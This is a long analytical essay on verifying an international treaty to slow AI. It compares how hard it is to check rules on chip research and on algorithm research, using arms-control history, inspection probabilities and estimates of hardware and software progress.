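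Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites that month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors still had no access to those sites in November 2026, and had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but had not let anyone inspect it, according to Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

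### A secret programme under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but does not mention research. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop vaccines and other civilian products. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

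Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme. If the number was 30,000 and one senior scientist defected in about 15 years, the rate was one such defection per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a 200-person project would have about a 0.04% chance of a defection in a given year. The rate would probably be higher in most countries today, because the Soviet Union closed its borders and punished dissent severely. Even so, a treaty that relied mainly on whistleblowers could miss a very large programme for many years.

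Inspections might not have settled the matter quickly either. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that seemed unsuited to civilian work, but their hosts denied that it was for weapons. Governments later held talks on adding an inspection system to the convention. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the talks failed partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

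### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

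The difference between three and seven inspections could matter a lot. Suppose inspectors have narrowed a year's suspicious tremors to 20, of which three are secret tests, and choose sites at random. They have a 40% chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections and a 75% chance with seven. If the list contains 200 tremors, still with three tests among them, the chances fall to about 4% and 10%. Instruments that could cut the list from 200 to 20 would therefore help more than four extra visits.

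Later that year, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It did not cover underground tests. Governments did not complete a treaty banning those until 1996, and it is still not in force.

Searching for AI research on small servers is more like checking the longer list of tremors. If a forbidden project were in one of 1,000 possible buildings in a country, the 20 annual challenge inspections in MIRI's draft would have a 2% chance each year of finding it by luck.

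### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments seldom agree to arms limits that would save both sides money. The risk of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a government could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors may also learn things that would help their own country win a war. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspected country becomes less safe.

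Their model begins with a country that stays closed to inspectors, so its rival relies on spies and satellites. In each period, a secret weapons effort has a chance λ of succeeding. If it fails, the rival has a chance τ of noticing it. An agreement can hold if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k.

Here S is the total value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is how much better off the cheating country would be with the weapon than if the agreement collapsed, and k is the cost of the effort. The factor δ, which is below 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones. The left side is the largest reward the country could expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it could expect to gain.

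For example, if λ = 0.1, S = 1, G = 6, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the agreement holds only when τ is at least 44%. If spies and satellites give a 20% chance of detection, the country would have to admit inspectors to make up the difference. But if the inspectors also learned where its army was weakest, the country might be safer without an agreement, so in some cases no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe.

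The 1963 treaty fits this argument well, because the two sides agreed to ban the tests they could detect without inspections. Coe and Vaynman find a similar pattern between the world wars, when the most successful agreement limited large warships, which spies could count. The argument also fits Iran, which accepted daily visits to Natanz but resisted access to military sites.

Iran has had another reason to worry about inspections since 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed sites that inspectors had visited. The attackers may not have used information from inspections, since their intelligence services had watched those sites for years. But other governments may consider the risk that inspections could help an attacker before they let inspectors into a secret data centre or chip laboratory.

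The theory correctly implies that a country might cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, where cheating had so little chance of being detected, but it doesn't explain why the others signed. The United States had little to lose because it had already decided in 1969 to give up biological weapons. The theory also doesn't explain why the Iran agreement collapsed, since the American withdrawal followed a change of president rather than a discovery by inspectors.

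For AI, War on the Rocks adds that the same software that helps detect a forbidden training run could also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. For example, a list of when a company's chips were busy might reveal how often it runs experiments. The article proposes monitoring systems that, like Scher's automated code review, report only what matters for compliance, and that let the inspected country check what they collect. It concedes that nobody knows whether such a system would work against a determined government.

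### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why inspection is easier to accept for some technologies than for others. They consider how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. They classified 24 military technologies and compared the results with the history of arms control.

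| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

The bottom right corner of the table is called the "dead zone". Biotechnology has similar problems, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. That helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. The 1963 dispute fits the table less well, because inspectors then had to tell explosions from earthquakes rather than from civilian activity.

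The Iran agreement suggests that nuclear technology is too varied for a single label. Few industries need centrifuges that enrich uranium, so inspectors could watch the centrifuges closely without learning much about the rest of the economy. Section T covered more ordinary equipment. Blanc notes that oil exploration laboratories also use multi-point detonation systems, and scientists in many fields run simulations on powerful computers. As the theory predicts, the agreement had detailed inspection rules for centrifuges and almost none for the equipment in Section T.

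The classification is qualitative and leaves out political causes, so it can't predict whether a particular treaty will succeed. Inspectors under an AI treaty would also have to make a different distinction, between permitted and forbidden research, both of which might be civilian. EUV lithography is somewhat like nuclear technology, because the same machine can serve permitted and forbidden projects but very few organisations have one. Research on algorithms is closer to the dead zone, because a university studying medical images may use the same chips, programming language and training methods as a covert project.

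### How far the comparison with centrifuges goes

Inspectors can count AI chips, watch the factories that make them and number the critical parts, much as they did with centrifuges, but there are far more chips. The 2015 agreement allowed Iran 6,104 installed centrifuges of its oldest type at two sites. The world had the equivalent of roughly 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. If inspectors spent as much time per chip as the IAEA spent per centrifuge, the work would take almost 50,000 people working 220 days a year. Inspectors could save much of this labour by checking whole data centres at once, but they would still have to deal with many companies and countries instead of one state programme.

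A small error in counting equipment would also matter more for AI research than for uranium enrichment. Iran would have needed thousands of its oldest centrifuges to turn natural uranium into enough material for one bomb in a year, so losing track of eight would have been a minor problem. Eight missing H100s would be enough to repeat many of the published experiments behind today's language models.

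The politics would also differ. Iran was under heavy sanctions and accepted inspections that the other parties did not accept in return, whereas the United States and China would each have to open their laboratories to the other.

The largest difference between nuclear technology and AI software is how knowledge spreads. Iran obtained drawings for its first centrifuge in 1987 through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had taken the design from a European company. It did not enrich uranium in a full group of linked centrifuges until 2006, because it had to make the parts and learn to run the machines. A team that received a forbidden training algorithm could copy the file at no cost and start using it the same day, if it had the chips.

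## Which rules are harder to verify, and why the answer is uncertain

A rule on software research is probably harder to verify than a rule on hardware research. Both kinds of research can go on unseen in an office, but a better chip, unlike a better algorithm, has to be made in a factory before it is of much use. This gives inspectors enforcing a hardware rule more to look for and more time to find it. The ranking is uncertain, though, because it depends on how the rules are worded and on several quantities that nobody has measured well.

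An article in War on the Rocks raises three questions about inspecting an AI agreement: what inspectors would have to observe, what else they would learn by looking, and whether they would detect a breach early enough for the discovery to be useful. The table applies these and three other questions to the two rules.

| Test | Hardware research | Software research | Easier to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
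| Can inspectors measure the violation? | Partly: they can test a finished chip, but not a design they have never seen | Poorly: the gain from a method changes with the scale of training | Hardware |
| How many sites must they watch? | A few dozen advanced fabs, plus any office where engineers design chips | Any building that could hold one server | Hardware for fabs, neither for design |
| How much lawful work looks the same? | Much of the chip industry, including work on phone chips | Much of machine-learning research, in universities as well as companies | Neither |
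| How intrusive is inspection? | Inspectors see the design files and manufacturing methods of a limited number of companies | Inspectors see the code, messages and careers of thousands of people | Hardware, slightly |
| How long after a breach does the benefit arrive? | Usually years | Days to months | Hardware |
| Can governments undo the result? | They can destroy the chips but not the knowledge | They can't recall a copied method or model | Hardware |

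Once hardware research reaches a factory, the clearest difference between verifying hardware and software rules is the number of sites inspectors would have to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips on processes finer than 14 nanometres in 2023. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. A server with eight H100s needs only a tenth of that power, so inspectors looking for small algorithm teams would also have to search many places that don't appear in any count of data centres.

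The last test matters once inspectors have found something. If they find 50,000 forbidden chips, they can seal, monitor or crush them, and the owner needs another production run to replace them. If they find a forbidden training method, they can delete the files they find but can't know whether other copies exist. A large model trained with that method still needs many chips to run, so governments could keep it off monitored clusters, but they couldn't be sure that every copy was gone.

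### The delay between breach and benefit

A chip designed in breach of the rules must go through several more stages before anyone benefits from it. After the design work and test wafers, a fab has to start volume production, another plant has to package the chips with memory, and a data centre has to install them. Even then, the first batch is small compared with the chips the country already owns.

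Ansari reports an estimate of how long this takes without secrecy. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a device that counts a chip's operations, and another four years to get it into enough of the world's chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The estimate is for a monitoring feature rather than a faster chip, but both have to go through the same design offices and factories. A government could move faster, especially if it wanted only a few thousand chips. OpenAI's claim of nine months from initial design to tape-out suggests how short the design stage can be.

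Suppose a country replaces a fifth of its AI chips each year with a new type that is twice as fast. Its total computing power grows by 20% in the first year and doubles after five years. A training method that halves the necessary computation has the same effect as doubling the speed of all the existing chips, as soon as engineers have copied it and checked that it works.

This delay changes how good detection has to be. If inspectors have the same chance d of discovering a project each year, their chance of discovering it within t years is

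1 − (1 − d)ᵗ.

If verifiers have a 20% chance each year of finding a chip project that needs five years to become useful, they have a 67% chance of finding it in time. Even if they have a 70% chance each year of finding an algorithm team, their chance of finding it in time is only 26% if the team's method becomes useful after three months.

In practice, the chance of detection would be low while the chip was only a set of files and would rise when the fab began to process wafers. Inspectors might discover the breach years after it began, by noticing an unfamiliar layout on a test wafer. For hardware, that can be soon enough, because nobody has gained much computing power yet and the government concerned can still stop production.

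For software, the same late discovery would often come after the damage was done. By the time inspectors read the experiment logs, someone may have used the method to train a model and copied both to another site. Punishing the team might deter others, but it would not remove the advantage. A rule on algorithms therefore depends much more on deterring violations or catching them within weeks.

There are exceptions for both software and hardware. A software method that can be shown to work only in a large training run takes longer to prove, which gives reviewers of monitored clusters time to notice it. Some hardware improvements take less time than a new chip. Better networking equipment, for example, can make existing chips work together more efficiently.

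### The argument that hardware rules are easier

Most specialists who compare the two think that chips are easier to control than algorithms. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisory board, argues that computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large AI projects need so much physical equipment. Harack, Trager and colleagues reach the same view in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, because computing hardware is a physical asset. The AI Futures Project concedes, in a list of open questions about its *Plan A*, that a version that mainly limited computing power instead of algorithms would be more enforceable, even though the plan relies on holding back algorithmic progress while computing power keeps growing.

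These judgements concern how many chips exist and how their owners use them. They don't directly compare research on chips with research on algorithms. Extending them to research requires the further argument that nobody can benefit from a better chip design without a fab.

Koopmanschap and Barten provide some support for this. They examined how well different verification methods would hold up if smaller amounts of computing power were forbidden. They think nobody could build a secret fab for leading AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex. If smaller numbers of simpler chips became dangerous, secret fabs would become more feasible, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to remain larger and easier to detect than the hidden data centres they would supply. Inspectors could then concentrate on factories and accept not seeing every design.

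That may be nearly enough for a government that only wants to hold back AI while the treaty lasts, but not for one that also wants to stop its rival from stockpiling designs to use after it ends.

A successful rule on hardware research would also make other inspections easier by slowing gains in chip efficiency. According to Scher and Thiergart, chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a hidden data centre that needs 10 megawatts today could do the same work with just under 1 megawatt in five years.

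That reduction would make data centres much harder to find by satellite. A 10-megawatt data centre, which holds about 10,000 H100s, usually has large cooling towers beside a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American figures showing that only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same kind of air-cooled machines as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A data centre with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside. Freezing chip efficiency would keep the larger sites visible for longer.

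### The argument that they are harder

One argument against the usual ranking is that counting AI chips does not help find chip designers. An algorithm team needs at least a few AI chips for its experiments, and most treaty proposals would count those. A chip design team runs its simulations mainly on ordinary server processors, which businesses of every kind own in huge numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these processors out of their analysis, and so do most proposals. For the research stage alone, this could make a rule on chip design harder to verify than a rule on algorithms.

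The team will eventually need a fab, though, and probably more than once, since first samples rarely work well enough for production. This argument is strong where inspectors have access to every capable fab, but much weaker for a country whose own fabs are outside the inspection system or whose security services control who may enter.

The second objection is that the lawful chip industry is very large. Major chip companies employ far more people than the top AI companies, and many of those employees use the same tools and skills as a forbidden project would. Inspectors could avoid judging most of this work by comparing layouts at the fab and testing finished chips. They wouldn't have to decide what each engineer intended if they could establish that no forbidden design went into production.

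That reply fails for research on manufacturing processes. Suppose a fab finds a way to reduce faults in phone chips, and the improvement also raises its yield of AI chips, so the country gets 10% more of them from the same number of wafers. The fab has hidden nothing, and the AI chips have the same design and speed as before. A treaty could forbid such improvements for phone chips as well, which would be very costly, or it could cap the output of AI chips so that yield no longer mattered. Without one of these measures, this part of a hardware rule would be about as hard to verify as a rule on algorithms.

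The third objection is that states can hide hardware research, as China did with its EUV prototype. But almost two years after the prototype was reportedly completed, it had still not made a working chip. A treaty body with a right to inspect and a good lead would have had several years to find the building. A comparable secret about an algorithm could have been used in the next training run.

### Unknowns that could change the ranking

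The wording of the rules could by itself change which is harder to verify. Suppose a treaty bans fabs from making chips above a performance ceiling, does not restrict chip design, and bans all new training methods. The hardware rule would be far easier to verify. Suppose instead that it bans all work on chip architecture but restricts software only by requiring approved methods in very large training runs. Inspectors could then check most of the software rule at large data centres, but would have to search design offices for breaches of the hardware rule.

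Draft agreements differ widely on what to forbid. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that set an absolute limit on the computation in a training run, and the highest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest, 10²⁴. Governments could test a definition before signing it by giving 200 past research projects to an American panel and a Chinese panel and asking each which ones the treaty would forbid. If the panels disagreed about 60 of them, better inspections would not settle whether a laboratory had broken the rule.

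The size of hidden chip stocks is easier to measure, at least in principle. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which has matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these 4.5 million too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before a deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence.

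A treaty body could better estimate the share of chips it can locate by picking 1,000 serial numbers at random from the manufacturers' production records and asking to see each chip. If inspectors found 985, the estimate would be 98.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. The sample would include smuggled chips because it would come from production records rather than from declared owners. However, some of the missing chips would be broken rather than hidden, and the test would require every manufacturer's cooperation.

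Better estimates of the number of hidden chips would help verify rules on large training runs more than rules on small experiments. At the end of 2025, 0.1% of the world's AI computing power was about 22,000 H100 equivalents. A secret project with so few chips would struggle to keep up with the largest companies. But it could have the equivalent of 2,750 servers with eight H100s each, and on Barnett's figures, one server of that size was enough for about half of the innovations behind two leading models.

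How much computing power the research needs is therefore a separate question. The AI Futures Project estimates that if AI systems were doing the research, cutting the research's computing power tenfold would slow progress about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would be about 36 times slower, with a range of 12 to 64. The AI Futures Project attributes most of this uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving now.

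Experiments could reduce that uncertainty. Researchers could give equally skilled teams eight, 100 or 1,000 chips each, ask them to improve the same training method, and test all their results at large scale. If the teams with eight chips did nearly as well as the others, inspectors could not rely on chip counts to restrain software research. If the eight-chip teams' ideas mostly failed at scale, a software rule would be much easier to verify. The trials would have to last long enough to include failed ideas, which published papers usually leave out.

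### Automated research and unfamiliar technology

If only research were automated, secret hardware and software projects would both need fewer experts, but a chip project would still need a fab. This would probably widen the gap in how hard the two rules are to verify.

Automated factories might narrow the gap again. If robots could build and run a fab, fewer technicians would know about it, and outside suppliers might visit less often. The plant would still need machines, electricity and materials. The AI Futures Project lists how fast robots could build more robots as an open question, and better answers would help show how long secret fabs will remain impractical. One simple measure to track is the number of people a fab needs per thousand wafers.

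The evidence on automating AI research is more developed but still disputed. An August 2026 review by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that AI will do over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. It also notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. IFP recommends that companies publish how much of their research they have automated. Besides the share of code written by AI, treaty planners would need to know how long AI systems can work on a research problem before a person has to correct them.

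New kinds of hardware or learning methods are the hardest of these unknowns to measure. If someone designed a competitive chip that older plants could make, inspectors would have to watch many more factories. A learning method that worked well on ordinary computers would be worse for both rules, since AI chips would no longer be a bottleneck. Harack and colleagues expect specialised chips to remain important however the methods change, because hardware built for a task greatly outperforms hardware that isn't. That is likely for methods like today's, but it is a forecast, and no test can rule out a future invention.

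### How ready the verification technology is

Ansari used published engineering and policy research to rate 20 ways of using chips and computing facilities to enforce rules. Where sources disagreed about how developed a technology was, he used the more cautious assessment. The table gives examples from each of his four levels.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspections, cloud companies' records, export controls, rough checks of electricity use |
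| Needs engineering but no basic research | A register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | Devices that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them with cryptographic keys |

Ansari's main finding is that the tools a treaty would need most are among the least developed. For example, the H100 chip has a secure mode that can prove what program it is running, but the mode did not yet work across many chips together, and a large training run uses thousands. Software can recognise AI training from a computer's activity with 95% accuracy, but only where the owner cooperates, and nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published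 figure for how often electricity monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training.

This immaturity is a bigger problem for the software rule. Inspectors can already visit fabs and examine chips with existing methods, but several of the methods needed to check algorithms inside a data centre without exposing company secrets don't exist yet. But Ansari's list is mostly about where chips are and what they are doing, and few of the tools on it would help to find a chip design team, or an algorithm team with its own undeclared server.

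Estimates of the waiting time vary with the kind of equipment. Features built into new chips would take the five and a half to eight years mentioned above, and Ansari warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about rules on computing in data centres. They propose installing separate verification devices there, which could be fitted to existing chips, and building a jointly checked data centre to analyse the results privately. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, give an initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

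Governments can test whether verification tools are ready by paying people to try to break them. IFP recommends sharing hardware for testing, holding prize competitions and building one fully verifiable data centre. A useful trial would record how often skilled attackers hid a forbidden training run, how often the system accused an honest operator, and how much secret information leaked. Without such results, calling a tool ready means only that it works when nobody is trying to defeat it.

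### What intelligence services can see

Public research may underestimate what governments can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit of about 10,000 H100 equivalents largely on one public experiment, in which a program looked for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Those are very few cases, and an intelligence service could combine better images with intercepted messages, informants and purchase records.

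Deliberate concealment would make data centres harder to find than they were in the experiment, where no one was trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they say this estimate is very uncertain. They expect the search for hidden computing power to fail sooner than the monitoring of new or declared chips.

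Intelligence could help verify either rule. Satellites and purchase records are better suited to finding fabs, while intercepted messages and informants might expose a small algorithm team or a chip design office. If a government had an agent inside its rival's leading laboratory, it might be more confident about the software rule than any published study would justify. It would not tell outsiders and might not tell its treaty partners. Officials and independent researchers could therefore reasonably reach different conclusions about the same treaty.

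### How confident specialists are

After reviewing 28 verification mechanisms, Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify restrictions on AI research, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. He considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. He is more definite that whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could begin soon, because they need little new technology, whereas most checks on what chips are doing need a good deal of it.

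Harack and colleagues are more confident about a narrower question, which is whether governments could verify rules on data-centre computing. They judge that governments could not do this today but could after five years of serious effort, even assuming that developers could spread training over many small sites, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Their answer for detecting and responding to AI emergencies is only "maybe" after five years, and they expect limited success for AI-enabled weapons. A favourable answer for declared data centres does not show that inspectors could verify rules on a small research team they don't know about.

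Baker and colleagues, some of them at the research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts and describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect cheats could get around the three technical layers until research advances much further. They say it is unclear how well the three human layers work. Their confidence applies only to large-scale computing, and their study is a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed.

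Ansari is confident about which technologies exist but much less confident about whether the missing ones will be ready in time. His readiness ratings are one person's reading of the literature, but Baker and colleagues also conclude that the technical tools could not yet withstand a determined state.

In its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project both stays hidden and advances fast enough to win. Because this estimate combines two chances, we can't tell from it how likely inspectors are to find the project. For instance, a 50% chance of staying hidden and a 15% chance of advancing fast enough would give 7.5%. The AI Futures Project also reports that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

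One reader objected that a government might cheat even with poor odds of winning. The government would already gain from signing if the treaty slowed its rival, and a covert project would give it an extra chance to win. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that cheating would not be worthwhile. It doesn't change the chance of detection, but it is a reason to start with a higher estimate of how likely a rival is to cheat.

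### What three years without a detection would prove

If inspectors find nothing, the country may be following the rules or may have hidden a project well. The more likely the inspectors were to find a project if one existed, the stronger the evidence that the country is complying.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a country begins the treaty with a covert programme. Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and three years pass without a detection. If p is the initial chance and d the yearly chance of detection, the chance that a programme exists after n quiet years is

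p(1 − d)ⁿ ÷ [p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p].

If 200 of 1,000 imaginary countries have a covert programme and inspectors detect 70% of the remaining programmes each year, 60 are still hidden after the first year, 18 after the second and about five after the third. By then, inspectors have found nothing in about 805 countries, made up of the 800 without a programme and the five or so still hiding one. The chance that any one of these countries is cheating is therefore about 0.7%.

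If the yearly detection rate is only 20%, 160 programmes are still hidden after one year, 128 after two and 102 after three. The chance that a country is cheating, given that inspectors have found nothing there in three years, is then 102 out of 902, or about 11%, down from 20% at the start. Inspectors would need more than 16 years without a detection to lower that chance to 0.7%, which the better system does in three.

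Both rates are illustrative and could be wrong by a lot for a real treaty. The higher one might describe a search for mass production of a new chip at fabs under full inspection, and the lower one a search for a few people with a server. If a government thinks the two rates are equally likely, three years in which inspectors find nothing reduce its suspicion to about 6%. Almost all of the remaining suspicion comes from the possibility that the lower rate is the right one.

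The calculation also assumes that inspectors have a new chance to find the programme each year, but there may be some programmes they can never find. If they find 70% of programmes in the first year and can never find the other 30%, suspicion falls to 7% and stays there, however many more years they find nothing. This is a realistic worry about a small project in a closed country, because whatever hid it in the first year would probably continue to hide it.

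Governments may also start cheating later. Suppose that each year 5% of the honest countries start a covert programme. With 70% detection, the chance that a country is cheating after three years in which inspectors found nothing would be about 3% instead of 0.7%. With 20% detection, it would still be about 20%, so three years of inspections would provide almost no reassurance.

False alarms would complicate verification further, because a single alarm would no longer prove that a country was cheating. If honest countries set off an alarm in 5% of years and cheats in 20%, an alarm in the first year would raise the probability of cheating from 20% to only 50%. A government could ignore doubtful alarms to avoid false accusations, but a year without an alarm would then be weaker evidence that a country was complying.

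Governments could estimate their detection rate by hiding practice projects on their own territory and asking inspectors to find them. They would need many such exercises to get a precise estimate. If inspectors found seven out of ten projects within a year, the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. If they found 70 out of 100, the range would narrow to between 60% and 79%. The estimate might still be too high for real violations, since a state that risked sanctions or an attack would probably hide its project more carefully than the organisers of an exercise would.

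## How verification uncertainty changes the slowdown a treaty needs

Governments would sign a treaty to slow AI because they want time for safety research or political preparation. The treaty can give them enough time even if inspectors miss a few secret teams making slow progress, but if too much research escapes detection, AI will reach a dangerous level before anyone is ready.

### A limit on yearly growth

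Suppose AI becomes dangerous once the leading model has 100 times as much effective compute behind it as today's best. Call the natural logarithm of this gap M, and the number of years governments want W. The treaty is strict enough if

yearly log growth in effective compute ≤ M ÷ W.

Logarithms simplify the arithmetic because they turn multiplied growth factors into sums. For a 100-fold gap, M is ln(100), or about 4.6. If governments want ten years, log growth must stay below 0.46 a year, which means effective compute can grow about 1.6-fold annually. The AI Futures Project's target of 2040, about 13 years away, would lower the limit to 0.35.

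Since effective compute is the product of software efficiency, chip performance and the number of chips, its log growth is a sum:

log growth = a × ln(software growth) + b × ln(chip performance growth) + c × ln(chip number growth).

The factors a, b and c are leakages, the shares of pre-treaty progress that continue despite the rules. A leakage of 0 means progress has stopped, and a leakage of 1 means the rule has no effect.

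Leakage is different from the share of violations that inspectors miss. One hidden team might find the most important method and pass it on, while ten others find nothing. Leakage also includes lawful research that happens to improve general models, which inspectors would not try to stop.

Nobody knows how large the real gap is. By the estimates in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), a 100-fold gap in effective compute would make an AI system's time horizon about eight times longer, for example two months instead of a week. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes half the time. Misjudging the gap has a limited effect on the treaty because M is a logarithm. If the gap were 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold, the ten-year limit would rise only from 0.46 to 0.69.

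### When chip research could continue

This illustration assumes that, without a treaty, software efficiency triples each year, chips get 1.35 times better and the number of chips grows 1.65-fold. Together, the two hardware rates give 2.23-fold annual growth in computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected almost the same growth, 2.25-fold, for the world's AI computing power in April 2025. The largest training runs have grown faster than this because companies have put a larger share of the world's chips into each run and trained for longer.

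In natural logarithms, the annual growth rates are 1.10 for software, 0.30 for chip performance and 0.50 for chip numbers, which add up to 1.90. At that rate, AI would close the 100-fold gap in about two and a half years. To extend that to ten years, the treaty has to remove about three-quarters of the growth.

Suppose governments freeze the number of chips and 10% of software progress leaks. Software then contributes 0.11 a year. Unrestricted chip research would add 0.30, for a total of 0.41, which is still within the limit. But if 50% of software progress leaks, software contributes 0.55, which exceeds the limit even if all hardware progress has stopped.

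Whether a treaty needs a rule on hardware research therefore depends partly on how well inspectors can verify the rule on software research. With these rates and a frozen number of chips, a treaty can last ten years without a hardware research rule if less than about 15% of software progress leaks. Between 15% and 42%, it can last that long only with the rule. Above 42%, even a perfect hardware rule is not enough, though at 50% it still extends the time from 5.4 years to 8.4. If 20% of hardware progress also leaks, the upper threshold falls from 42% to about 36%.

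Freezing the number of chips is demanding, because a cap on yearly production would still let the total grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025 to roughly 22 million H100 equivalents, so about 15 million of those were new. If fabs kept adding 15 million a year and none wore out, total computing power would be nearly eight times as large after ten years. That growth would average 0.20 a year, almost half of the allowed growth. To keep the total constant, fabs could make only enough chips to replace those that wore out.

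### How fast software and hardware are improving

Researchers disagree most about software. Epoch AI describes two ways to measure its progress. One is to choose a level of performance and see how much less computation newer AI models need to reach it. The other is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Both methods depend on data from few AI models, and companies often don't publish how much computation they used. At one level of performance, the data implied an absurd 30,000-fold improvement per year.

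*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses prices to measure progress instead. The cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Counting only open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the study attributes about a threefold yearly gain to algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models evaluated on different tests on a single scale. Its main method gives sixfold yearly progress, but individual comparisons range from twofold to 400-fold. The highest overall estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

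The table shows how much software progress could leak at each rate if governments still wanted ten years and had stopped all hardware progress. Epoch AI calculated the lowest rate from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

| Source | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Highest leakage that allows ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2-fold | 57% |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 42% |
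| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 37% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 26% |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 20% |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 11% |

Epoch AI's tenfold figure is one author's best guess, and he gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. He thinks better training data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less computation. One way to do this is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the computation. Distillation would help a covert project catch up, but it requires a better model to copy, so it doesn't by itself take the leading developer past a new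 threshold. The lower rates are probably a better guide to the leader's progress, and the higher ones to how quickly others could follow.

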